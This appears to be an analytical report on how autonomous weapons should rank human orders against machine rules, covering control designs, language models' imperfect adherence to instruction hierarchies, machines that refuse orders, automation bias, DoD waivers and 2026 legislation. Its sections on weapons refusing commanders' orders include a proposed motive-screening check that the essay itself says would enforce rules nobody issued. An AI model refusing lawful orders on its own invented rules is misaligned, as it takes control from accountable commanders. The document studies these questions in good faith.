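AULA sends unresolved conflicts to a person. Software outside the AI system allows each proposed act, denies it, escalates it to a responsible person, or forwards it to another control system. The battery's third situation would therefore go to an officer. An AULA component that learns from officers' past decisions can refuse an act or request further approval, but it cannot allow an act that the signed rules forbid. For some classes of attack, the rules can require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer.

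A drone that has lost its radio link cannot escalate a decision. AULA therefore stores some rules on a chip inside the machine, with limits on the area, duration and types of target. The machine's authority ends when it reaches those limits, and a recall order takes effect only when the link returns. This would suit the drone swarm from the opening section, whose target, a tank formation, had scattered by the time the swarm arrived. But it could be disastrous for an air defence battery if an attack destroyed headquarters' radio at 11 p.m. and the battery's authority expired at midnight. A designer would need a separate rule for self-defence.

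Devitt focuses on how a commander should prepare before giving up contact with the machine. An advance control directive would describe the machine, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations and the commander's tolerance for risk. It would also separate what the manufacturer designed from what the commander authorised. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, and would watch fast engagements in slow motion. The battery's captain could then see the ten aircraft among the 15 alarms before signing the directive. This preparation is more serious than filling in the governor's tick boxes, and Devitt warns against letting box-ticking replace careful thought.

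Devitt acknowledges the weakness of the medical model. Much evidence shows that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and in complicated ways. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine's functions and that a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement. This solves only part of the problem, because the battlefield can still change, and a machine that cannot depart from its directive will keep following the directive after it stops making sense.

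None of these proposals comes with evidence from a weapon in the field. Devitt offers a method for others to develop. Blycha and colleagues use a fictional mountain search-and-rescue drone as their example, leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and list empirical validation as an open question. They also accept that badly drafted rules could do more harm than they prevent.

### Language models follow an order only some of the time

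In the designs above, an officer can read the rules and an engineer can check which one applied. A large language model has no such list of rules inside it. Its developers train it to give more weight to instructions from the organisation that deploys it than to a user's, and the least weight to instructions that appear in a document or web page. Training produces only a tendency to follow this order, so the model may follow it for one wording of a request and break it for another.

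In *IHEval* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested how often models follow the order by giving them conflicting instructions from different levels. The best open-source model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 mini on difficult conflicts, which raised its average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 mini, but its score gives a rough idea of the risk. If a model handled each conflict correctly 94.1% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have about a 70% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 conflicts. Some of these tests use deliberate attacks, so a model might do better with ordinary orders, but an enemy in war has strong reason to attack the model.

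Engineers can also keep the order outside the model, in conventional code that checks what the model produces. Kereopa-Yorke and co-authors at Flinders University in Australia tested this approach in a 2026 study described by Blycha and colleagues. They compared ten models from five companies with and without an outer layer of fixed rules. With the layer, the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates fell from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points, and every model became more accurate about what to refuse.

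A related Flinders study tested about 12,600 responses from four leading models and found that fixed rules improved all four. These systems gave advice on public services, and the researchers did not recommend them for highly autonomous AI agents. The results support keeping precedence in readable code, but they are weak evidence about weapons.

The outer code also depends on accurate facts. AULA's learning component cannot turn a "deny" into an "allow", but a separate AI classifier might wrongly label an aircraft as a missile. If the signed rules allow fire at missiles, the code will then allow the shot, even though it applied the order of the rules correctly.

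### Can anyone specify "hostile intent"?

Many important terms in rules of engagement are hard to turn into code. Even the tests for hostile intent are ambiguous. For example, the Sanremo handbook lists the use of fire-control radar both as a way to test for hostile intent and as a sign of hostility. If two navies programmed their ships to follow the handbook, one ship's test could make the other fire. Human captains might hesitate long enough to prevent this, but the software could finish the exchange in seconds.

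Proportionality raises a similar difficulty. *Setting the Stage* (Hollis, 2016) cites the objection that weighing civilian harm against military advantage depends too much on context for a programmer to cover every scenario. It also cites a problem that affects even precise rules. Teams write programs with millions of lines, and no member knows the whole program, so nobody can be certain how a particular command will interact with the rest.

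Arkin and colleagues are too optimistic when they reply that the requirements and prohibitions in the law of war and the rules of engagement are clear enough to express in fairly simple logic. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin himself lists turning international agreements into a form that machines can use among the "daunting problems" that remain, along with telling combatants from civilians.

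A stronger reply is that an officer can choose a narrow substitute for hostile intent for one mission, such as an object above a certain speed on a certain course, and refer everything else to a person. Nobody then has to define hostile intent for every possible war. Warships already use rules of this kind. The danger is that the machine will apply the substitute even when it no longer matches hostile intent, as the Patriot computer did with the Tornado.

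An uncrewed machine could also avoid some guesses by waiting. Arkin points out that a robot need not protect itself when it is unsure of a target. A patrol robot could let a suspicious person fire first, and then respond to a hostile act instead of predicting one. The battery cannot safely wait, because the first hostile act may kill its crew.

Defenders of automation can fairly point out that people also struggle with vague rules. In a 2006 US Army survey that Arkin cites, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines said they had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to. Just under 10% said their units modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. These figures are a good reason to write clearer rules for everyone, but they do not show that a machine would interpret vague rules better than people do.

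AULA offers another way to handle vague terms: a separate evaluator that can compare an act with a standard written in ordinary language and send doubtful cases to a person. This allows for more context than a speed limit does, but if the evaluator is an AI model, it would bring back the uncertainty of trained models. The objection is therefore convincing against software that applies "hostile intent" on its own in any situation. It is much weaker against software that applies a narrow trigger for a short mission, provided the officer who approves the trigger knows what it leaves out.

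### What engineers decide if nobody else does

A commander may approve every written rule and still leave important choices to the engineers who build the system. In the battery, they would include:

- **Certainty:** how sure the software must be before it calls a track a missile.
- **Silence:** whether a track that sends no friendly reply counts as hostile or merely unknown.
- **Time:** how long the system waits for headquarters, and how long an approval remains valid.
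- **Conflicts:** what happens when two rules have no ranking. If a program stops at the first rule that matches, the order of the lines in the code decides.
- **Lost contact:** whether the system continues, holds fire or shuts down.
- **Display:** what the operator sees, and how long the operator has to object.

Engineers have to fill each of these places for the system to run. They may choose sensibly, but they may not know how often friendly aircraft return with broken equipment or how much risk the commander will accept.

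Software can find some of these choices before deployment by listing every pair of rules that could conflict and has no ranking. Musandu's 14 rules make 91 pairs, many of which could never conflict, so an officer and a lawyer could work through the rest in a day or two. The certainty threshold is harder to set because no program can determine how many friendly aircraft a commander should risk to stop a missile. Engineers can at least present the choice in terms a commander can judge, since a captain who thinks "a 1% error rate" sounds safe may refuse to approve "ten aircraft for every five missiles."

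## Should a human always be able to overrule the machine, and may a machine refuse an order?

Engineers who fill in those settings also decide what happens when an officer orders a shot that the machine's rules forbid. When a soldier gets an order that conflicts with the rules, armies already favour the officer in almost every case.

### When soldiers must refuse

Under customary law, soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one that an ordinary person would immediately recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. According to an ICRC teaching text, this duty is simple to state but much harder for soldiers to carry out.

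Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, soldiers can plead superior orders only if they had a legal obligation to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes. Australia's Criminal Code sets the same three conditions. Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* traces Article 33 to a compromise between states that held that no order could excuse an international crime and others, chiefly the United States, that wanted to protect soldiers who could not tell in the confusion of battle whether an order was lawful.

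The Court first ruled on the defence in Al Hassan, a case about the armed group that had governed Timbuktu. It held that the defence covers people who commit a crime under orders but not people who only assist in one. Articles of War objects that a soldier who organises supplies from a distant command centre may find it even harder to judge an order. The same is true of a technician who loads target data into a machine.

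Countries also disagree about how far the duty extends. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) compares nine countries. Under American, British and Philippine rules, soldiers need only tell lawful orders from unlawful ones. German soldiers may also refuse an order that violates human dignity or has no military use.

The United States and Germany treated two officers who objected to the Iraq war very differently. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy in 2006 because he believed the war was unlawful. US military courts do not apply the duty to refuse unlawful orders to the decision to wage war, and he left the Army with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. A German major refused to work on a NATO computing project that might have supported the same war, and in 2005 a German court cleared him on grounds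 of freedom of conscience. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, finds a similar gap in current US doctrine, which has a clear rule for manifestly unlawful orders but no comparable rule for orders that look lawful and still raise constitutional concerns.

Refusing an order is risky even when the soldier is right. A British soldier who disobeys a lawful command can go to prison for up to ten years, and only a court can say for certain whether the command was lawful. In the 1970s, a draft provision of Additional Protocol I would have barred states from punishing anyone who refused an order to commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, but it failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed.

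### Four ways to rank the person and the machine

In two cases, the software of the invented air defence battery refuses an order from the battery's captain. In the helicopter case, the captain has just lost soldiers and orders the battery to shoot down a medical helicopter that both sides have agreed to let pass. The software correctly identifies the helicopter and refuses. In the missile case, the captain orders the battery to shoot down a missile heading for it, but the software mistakes the missile for a friendly aircraft and refuses.

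| Who prevails | Unlawful order (helicopter) | Mistaken refusal (missile) |
|---|---|---|
| The human, always | Helicopter shot down, unless another person refuses | Missile shot down |
| The machine's legal limits, always | Helicopter spared | Battery hit |
| Either may stop an attack, but neither alone may start one | Helicopter spared | Battery hit |
| It depends on the situation | Depends on who defines the situation | Missile shot down, if the rules treat this as self-defence |

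Letting the human always overrule the machine keeps a responsible person in charge and works well when the software is wrong. Protection against a criminal order then depends, as it always has, on someone else refusing to carry it out. Automation weakens that protection. If firing a missile once took five people and now takes one, a captain who gives a criminal order needs four fewer people to obey it.

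Letting the machine's legal limits always prevail would save the helicopter, but those limits depend on someone's interpretation of the law. In Schieman's example, the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and the US Army interpreted this in its 1956 manual as a ban on assassination and on offering rewards for an enemy "dead or alive". A programmer working only from the treaty's words would probably miss both prohibitions.

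Requiring the person and the machine to agree gives the same results in these two cases, but it can change the outcome when the software mistakes a friendly jet for a missile. A machine bound only by its legal limits could then fire by itself, whereas under the agreement rule the captain could stop it. The agreement rule also fits the duty under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to call off an unlawful attack.

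Requiring the captain and the software to agree before firing prevents more unlawful shots but also blocks more lawful ones. Suppose each approves one in ten unlawful shots and rejects one in ten lawful ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one unlawful shot in 100, but at least one of them will reject 19 lawful shots in 100. An air force could accept that for planned strikes, which can usually wait for better evidence, but a missile-defence battery that let through 19 incoming missiles in 100 would soon lose its crew.

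That is the best argument for making precedence depend on the situation. For example, the captain and the software might both have to approve every attack, but the captain could overrule the software's refusal when something was about to hit the battery. The captain could abuse this exception by calling the helicopter a threat, much as officers can avoid limits on planned strikes by describing a strike as defensive. A trigger based on measurements is harder to abuse. If the captain may overrule a refusal only for an object flying towards the battery at more than 600 knots, the exception doesn't cover helicopters. It doesn't cover slow attack drones either, so the battery would need another trigger for those.

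### The case for robots that refuse

Grimal and Pollard also start from Article 57, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions. They argue that commanders who have a machine that can check orders for mistakes will have a legal duty to use it and should respect its refusals. They compare the machine to the anti-stall system in an airliner, which lowers the nose when the pilot has raised it too far. They acknowledge that a faulty anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019.

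Their machine would put each order through four stages:

1. Confirm that the order is authentic.
2. Check that the target is military, that the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and that the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. Repeat these checks for as long as the order stands.
3. Compare the order with other treaties, the customs of war, military manuals and rules of engagement, and look for signs that the person giving it is acting out of revenge or self-preservation.
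4. Let the order go ahead, keep checking it, or refuse.

Refusal comes in three grades. In a passive refusal, the machine reports the problem and accepts a similar order if the officer gives one. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once but allows similar orders later. In a preventative refusal, it blocks later similar orders as well.

The grade of refusal matters more than the checks. In the missile case, the second stage fails because the software identifies a friendly aircraft instead of a military target. A passive refusal would let the captain repeat the order and save the battery, but it would also let the captain repeat the order to shoot down the helicopter. Passive refusal therefore leaves the human in charge and adds a pause, which might stop an officer who gave the order by mistake but not one who gave it deliberately.

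Grimal and Pollard seem undecided about this in their most extreme example, an order to launch a nuclear weapon. They recommend passive refusal because they think strategic decisions should stay with humans. But they conclude that a machine should abort a nuclear launch if its checks raise any "red flags", which is hard to reconcile with letting the same officer repeat the order.

The search for bad motives is the weakest part of their test. An officer's anger does not make an order to destroy an enemy tank unlawful, and a machine that refused the order would be enforcing a rule that no state or commander had issued.

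They are more convincing on conflicts between a government's own manual and a treaty. Their example is the Bush administration's attempt to narrow the definition of torture. They argue that the machine should put the treaty first and use manuals only to interpret it. But the government that wrote the manual would probably also load the machine's rules. A machine that can refuse orders therefore offers much better protection against a rogue captain than against a government that has decided to change the law's meaning.

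### Objections to a machine that can refuse

A machine that refuses to commit a war crime, as in the helicopter case, takes no authority away from commanders, because none of them has the authority to order one. But commanders can fairly complain when a machine refuses a lawful order. In the missile case, the captain loses the decision to whoever set the software's thresholds, perhaps an engineer at the company that supplied it. Arkin's ethical governor avoided this by letting two people together override a refusal.

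Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience for keeping lethal decisions with people. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but it fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately accepted responsibility to the commander, which no machine could have done in any sense that matters to a court or a wounded soldier.

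Ramos concludes that AI cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat, although autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean. Ramos also accepts that a system that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. The story is therefore a good argument against letting a machine start an attack, but if anything it supports letting one interrupt an attack.

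Another objection is that an enemy could exploit predictable refusals. Once fighters learn that the software will not fire at anything bearing a red cross, they can paint one on a truck full of rockets. This trick is already a war crime, and it fools human crews too. But a human crew that has been tricked will warn the next crew, while every copy of the software will keep refusing to fire until somebody updates it. An army could keep the exact limits secret, but then fewer lawyers and allies could check them. It could also let an officer overrule a refusal when separate evidence reveals the trick, which is another reason to avoid an absolute machine veto.

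The hardest objection concerns accountability. Article 33 depends partly on what a soldier knew, so a court can ask the soldier what the order said, what was visible and why it seemed lawful. A machine's logs can show which rule blocked a shot if the rules are in readable code. If a trained model made the decision to refuse, any explanation it gives may not describe the actual cause. Punishment doesn't help either. Grimal and Pollard consider disciplining a machine for insubordination and concede that losing leave or pay is unlikely to motivate it. The risk of prison discourages soldiers from careless refusals as well as brave ones. A machine has no such reason to be careful, so its owners have to test how often it refuses wrongly.

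### When may a person override a weapon?

These objections favour leaving people some power to overrule the machine, but that power does little good if nobody knows when to use it. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, found that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons leaves this unclear. They distinguish control by design, which comes from testing and legal review before anyone uses the weapon, from "finger on the button" control during an attack.

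Firlej and Taeihagh describe two imaginary weapons. A person sets the general terms of the attack for both, and the weapon then chooses the particular target. Nobody can stop Weapon A after that. An operator can veto Weapon B, but only within a very short time. Weapon B has a human on the loop by the usual definition, yet Firlej and Taeihagh doubt whether anyone really controls it. If Weapon B starts engaging targets beyond those its operator intended while fighting an enemy weapon that nobody will call off, stopping it might protect civilians but lose the fight. The directive did not explain what an operator should weigh before stepping in.

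The Pentagon replaced that directive in 2023, but Firlej and Taeihagh's argument for guidelines still holds, because an operator with three seconds to decide has no time to work out the criteria. A guideline for the battery might require the crew to stop any automatic shot at a track on the list of returning flights, and to let the shot proceed if they have no evidence of their own. Crews could then practise a specific decision. They might follow the guideline in a case it does not fit, so it should also let them stop a shot for other reasons.

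### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to advice from a machine (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

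Participants had to decide from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had completed extensive testing and training or was still in the process, and whether its advice was right.

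People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

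Switching can be the right choice, since an adviser is partly there to correct people. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is close to guessing has good reason to listen to almost any adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to a machine than about how often trained operators defer wrongly.

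In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to that question. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing as when it had not, while testing made little difference to how often the civilians switched.

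Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The difference on wrong advice is encouraging, but it may not come from military training. The cadets knew more about AI, volunteered for the study, and took it three years after the civilians. The study also did not test them under fire, and it could not measure cases where a machine raises no alarm and a person fails to notice a problem, which is the main danger for someone supervising an automatic weapon.

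### The Lavender target lists

The most serious public allegation about rushed human review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the military knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

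The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed targets. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before accepting a name.

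If the original account is right, a reviewer could approve 180 names in an hour. About 18 of them would be wrong, and checking that the target was a man would catch only the cases where the system had picked out a woman. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the more important decision came earlier, when commanders set the confidence threshold. The two accounts differ on review times, but under either one, a lower threshold sends reviewers more wrong names to catch. Setting that threshold was a separate decision from raising the limits on civilian deaths, which Israel did in October 2023.

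### What makes an override real

A person needs enough time to think before deciding whether to override the machine. Suppose the battery's radar detects a missile 60 seconds away, the software takes 10 seconds to classify it, and the crew must launch at least 20 seconds before impact. The captain then has 30 seconds to decide. If three missiles arrive together, the captain has 10 seconds for each, the same time Horowitz and Kahn gave people to compare pictures of aircraft. Designers can calculate this time before they promise anyone a veto. If it is only two or three seconds, the human decision is really whether to switch on automatic mode.

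Like the crews in the earlier shootdowns, the captain also needs evidence independent of the software's classification. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs prompt people to check a machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

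A reliable machine makes it harder to train crews to catch its mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew that has watched the software classify 500 tracks correctly will not expect the next classification to be wrong. Exercises should therefore include planted mistakes, so that crews practise both stopping a bad shot and overruling a bad refusal.

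Even a well-trained operator may keep quiet out of fear. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026), in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk*, argue that officers must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without retaliation. Automation adds a subtler pressure, because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An operator who stops an automatic shot and turns out to be wrong has visibly acted, while one who lets a bad shot go ahead can say that the machine recommended it. Inquiries should judge both by what they could reasonably have known at the time. That protection should also cover a captain who overrules a refusal and makes an honest mistake, but not one who orders a shot at a medical helicopter.

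## Who in a government may waive the rules for autonomous weapons?

A government official who waives a weapon's review can affect every shot it fires, long before any crew has seen it, while a captain who overrules a machine's refusal changes the outcome of only one shot. The fullest public account of who holds the power to waive reviews is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the Defense Secretary can rewrite it at any time within the law.

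### Which weapons need senior approval

Every weapon under the directive needs testing and a legal review. Only some also need approval from senior officials, and four questions decide which:

1. Does the directive cover the weapon? It leaves out mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones and munitions that an operator guides by hand.
2. Can the weapon select its own targets? A semi-autonomous weapon, whose operator selects each target or specific group, needs no senior approval unless it also has an autonomous mode.
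3. Does an exemption apply? One covers supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack. Another covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A third covers weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming. All three are limited to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.
4. Have the officials approved it before? An earlier approval also covers a new version, unless its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ too much from those they reviewed.

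A weapon needs two rounds of approval if it has no exemption or earlier approval under the four questions. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The second round comes before fielding, which includes sending a prototype into operational use. In that round, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. All three officials must agree in each round, so each has a veto.

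| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that strikes a tank its operator has picked out | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised battery that shoots down missiles heading for a staffed airfield | No | Local defence |
| The same battery with nobody supervising it | Yes | The exemption requires an operator who can intervene |
| Swarm that hunts any tank in an area | Yes | A class of targets is not a specific group |
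| Supervised gun that fires at people approaching a fence | Yes | People are not materiel |
| Jammer that chooses which drones to cut off from their pilots | No | Non-lethal and non-kinetic |

The local-defence exemption covers what Patriot and Aegis do in their automatic modes. It makes sense because armed forces have used such systems for decades and crews have little time to approve each shot. But under it, senior officials do not have to review the kind of weapon with the best-documented record of killing friendly pilots. If the software classifies a track as a missile, the track counts as materiel, even when it is a jet carrying two people.

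The exemptions probably matter more in practice than the waiver, because a service that classes its new weapon as semi-autonomous or defensive does not need one. The directive says Pentagon acquisition rules must require programmes to document that classification before development and again before fielding. A working group of policy staff, lawyers, testers and engineers can advise on doubtful cases, but only when a service or agency asks.

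Field commanders cannot move a weapon from one category to another without approval. The directive would require the battery's regional commander to get specific approval from Washington before running it unsupervised.

### What a waiver removes and what it leaves

The Deputy Secretary may waive the senior approvals and the section that lists what the panels must verify in cases of "urgent military need", but the rest of the directive stays in force.

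| Requirement | After a waiver | Who is still responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the two panels | Waived | Nobody |
| Panel's check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets | Waived | Nobody, though the law of war still requires precautions in attack |
| Realistic testing of hardware and software | Remains | The service building the weapon, and the Pentagon's test director for some programmes |
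| Legal review | Remains | The service |
| Trained and certified operators | Remains | The service |
| Obedience to the law of war and rules of engagement | Remains | Commanders and operators |

A waiver therefore removes outside reviewers more than it removes the requirements they check. Ordinarily, three officials outside the service must confirm that the testing was adequate and the legal review is complete. After a waiver, the service must still test the weapon, but it may be the only body that judges the results. The directive calls for "rigorous" testing without setting a minimum amount, so a service in a hurry could test less and still believe it had complied.

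Suppose the enemy learns to jam the link between the battery and its operators, and the Army wants permission to run the battery unsupervised. The Vice Chairman refuses because the software still mistakes too many aircraft for missiles. The waiver paragraph does not stop the acquisition chief from then asking the Deputy Secretary for a waiver. A waiver can therefore work as an appeal against a veto, although the paragraph's wording suggests a faster route for urgent cases. The Army Secretary and the regional commander could not request a waiver themselves, because only the four officials who sit on the panels may do so.

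The paragraph also has a drafting gap. It lets the Deputy Secretary waive the approvals, but it doesn't mention a separate paragraph that forbids combatant commanders to use a non-exempt weapon without them. Read literally, the Deputy Secretary could let the Army field the unsupervised battery while the commander who received it was still forbidden to use it. Pentagon lawyers would presumably treat the waiver as covering both paragraphs. A programmer who turned the directive into ranked rules would have to specify whether it does.

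Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any Deputy Secretary has ever signed a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in September 2023 that the department could not comment on how the review process applied to any particular weapon. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

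### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Defense Secretary to update the directive within 90 days and required a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026, Section 3(a)). The directive had no fixed revision cycle before then, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

The memorandum gives the drafters goals that can conflict. They must respect "the chain of command and operational authorities" and follow a policy that combines removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" with rigorous testing. Someone in the Pentagon must decide whether a second round of senior approval is an unnecessary barrier or part of the rigour the policy requires. The memorandum does not mention the waiver or repeat the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment over the use of force, so it leaves the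 drafters free to keep or change both passages.

The memorandum has a stricter rule for its own one-year supplier waivers. The head of the agency must personally report each one in writing within 30 days. The same rule would fit easily into the weapons directive.

The update was due on 3 September. As of early December, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued it. The department may have missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it. The 2023 text is the latest one available.

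The revision could change who needs approval even if it left the waiver unchanged. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover a whole "kill chain", the sequence of sensors, software and weapons that finds a target and strikes it. Under that definition, a battery that began taking its targets from another unit's drones might count as a new weapon and need a new review. Reviewers would then see the combination that does the killing, but they would also have much more to review, and pressure for waivers would probably grow.

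In a letter that June, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace and warned that a friendly-fire incident could lead other countries to restrict American bases or overflight. He said this would give an adversary a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in haste. He asked for answers by 26 June. His concern is reasonable, given how often air defence crews have mistaken returning jets for attackers. But a short deadline for rewriting a policy does not by itself shorten the testing of any weapon.

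### What Congress already requires

The Pentagon must already notify Congress of waivers and of changes to the directive, and must explain the changes. It must also send Congress a comprehensive report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In section 1061 of the defence act for 2026, Congress wrote the duty to report waivers into the US Code, the permanent collection of federal statutes, so the duty should survive a rewrite of the directive. But the public may never learn what the waiver notices contain, and the notices do not cover decisions to class a weapon as exempt. The yearly report may cover some of those decisions, depending on whether the Pentagon counts a supervised air defence battery as a lethal autonomous weapon.

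### What the Senate committee proposed for 2027

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and put rules for the weapons themselves into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes them. The draft would write the directive's review process into statute. It would also define more closely what "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands of a system:

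- Human operators can supervise it.
- They can intervene or end an engagement.
- A fail-safe lets them take manual control.
- It gives them adequate data to monitor it.
- It keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

Moving the review into statute would change who can make exceptions to it. A Deputy Secretary can waive the department's own policy but cannot waive an act of Congress unless the act allows it. Congress would therefore have to write any waiver into the statute, and it could also define urgency and set an end date, which the directive does not do. Without a waiver, the Pentagon would have to ask Congress for a new law in an emergency.

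The statute's rules on intervention could also be stricter than the directive, which allows a weapon that nobody can recall to keep operating if its designers have limited its time and area. A drone that has lost its radio link has nobody supervising it, so it would violate a statute that required supervision throughout each flight, but might comply with one that only required the weapon to allow for supervision in general.

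The committee wanted no exception for nuclear weapons. Its draft bars the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Under the draft, software could still assess an apparent attack and recommend targets, provided a person made the decision to launch. A president with a few minutes to act might depend almost completely on the software.

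The committee was willing to let the military use autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its Republican majority accepted language that came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Rules that both parties support are more likely to last, although these rules leave the military a lot of discretion.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called the negotiated text of the bill, which draws on the committee's version and one the House passed in July. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House committee released a final version the same day, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) describes two versions that still differed. The bill was not yet law, and the Senate committee's announcement did not mention the autonomy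 rules. They will be binding only if they are in the text that both houses pass and the president signs.

Section 113 of the negotiated bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), concerns standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. Many of those weapons would fall under the directive's exemption for local defence, so statutory standards could matter more for them than the senior review does.

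### Would the Autonomous Warfare Command decide how the weapons are used?

Under American law, the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and buy equipment, while combatant commanders run operations. Special Operations Command does some of both, so the Department of Defense's directive gives the head of that command the same duties as the service secretaries to test autonomous weapons, arrange legal reviews and submit weapons for approval.

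On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would have "service-like authorities" and "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). In May, the Pentagon had planned a more modest sub-unified command. *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) explains that such a command would take its authority from a parent combatant command and report to it.

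The plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command are fairly clear about its powers to buy and train, but not about its power to use weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November gives the command the mission of building and sustaining uncrewed systems with industry and delivering "persistent combat power". This phrase could mean supplying drones to other commanders or sending them into battle directly. The Senate committee's draft proposed a similar command whose tasks included training, doctrine and "operational employment" through other commands, which suggests that regional commanders would keep control of attacks.

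US Southern Command, which runs operations in Latin America, is setting up a separate body with almost the same name as Hegseth's command. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2026) that Southern Command's body will itself employ autonomous and semi-autonomous platforms. As a regional headquarters, Southern Command already has forces in the field and rules of engagement to follow, while Hegseth's command has neither so far.

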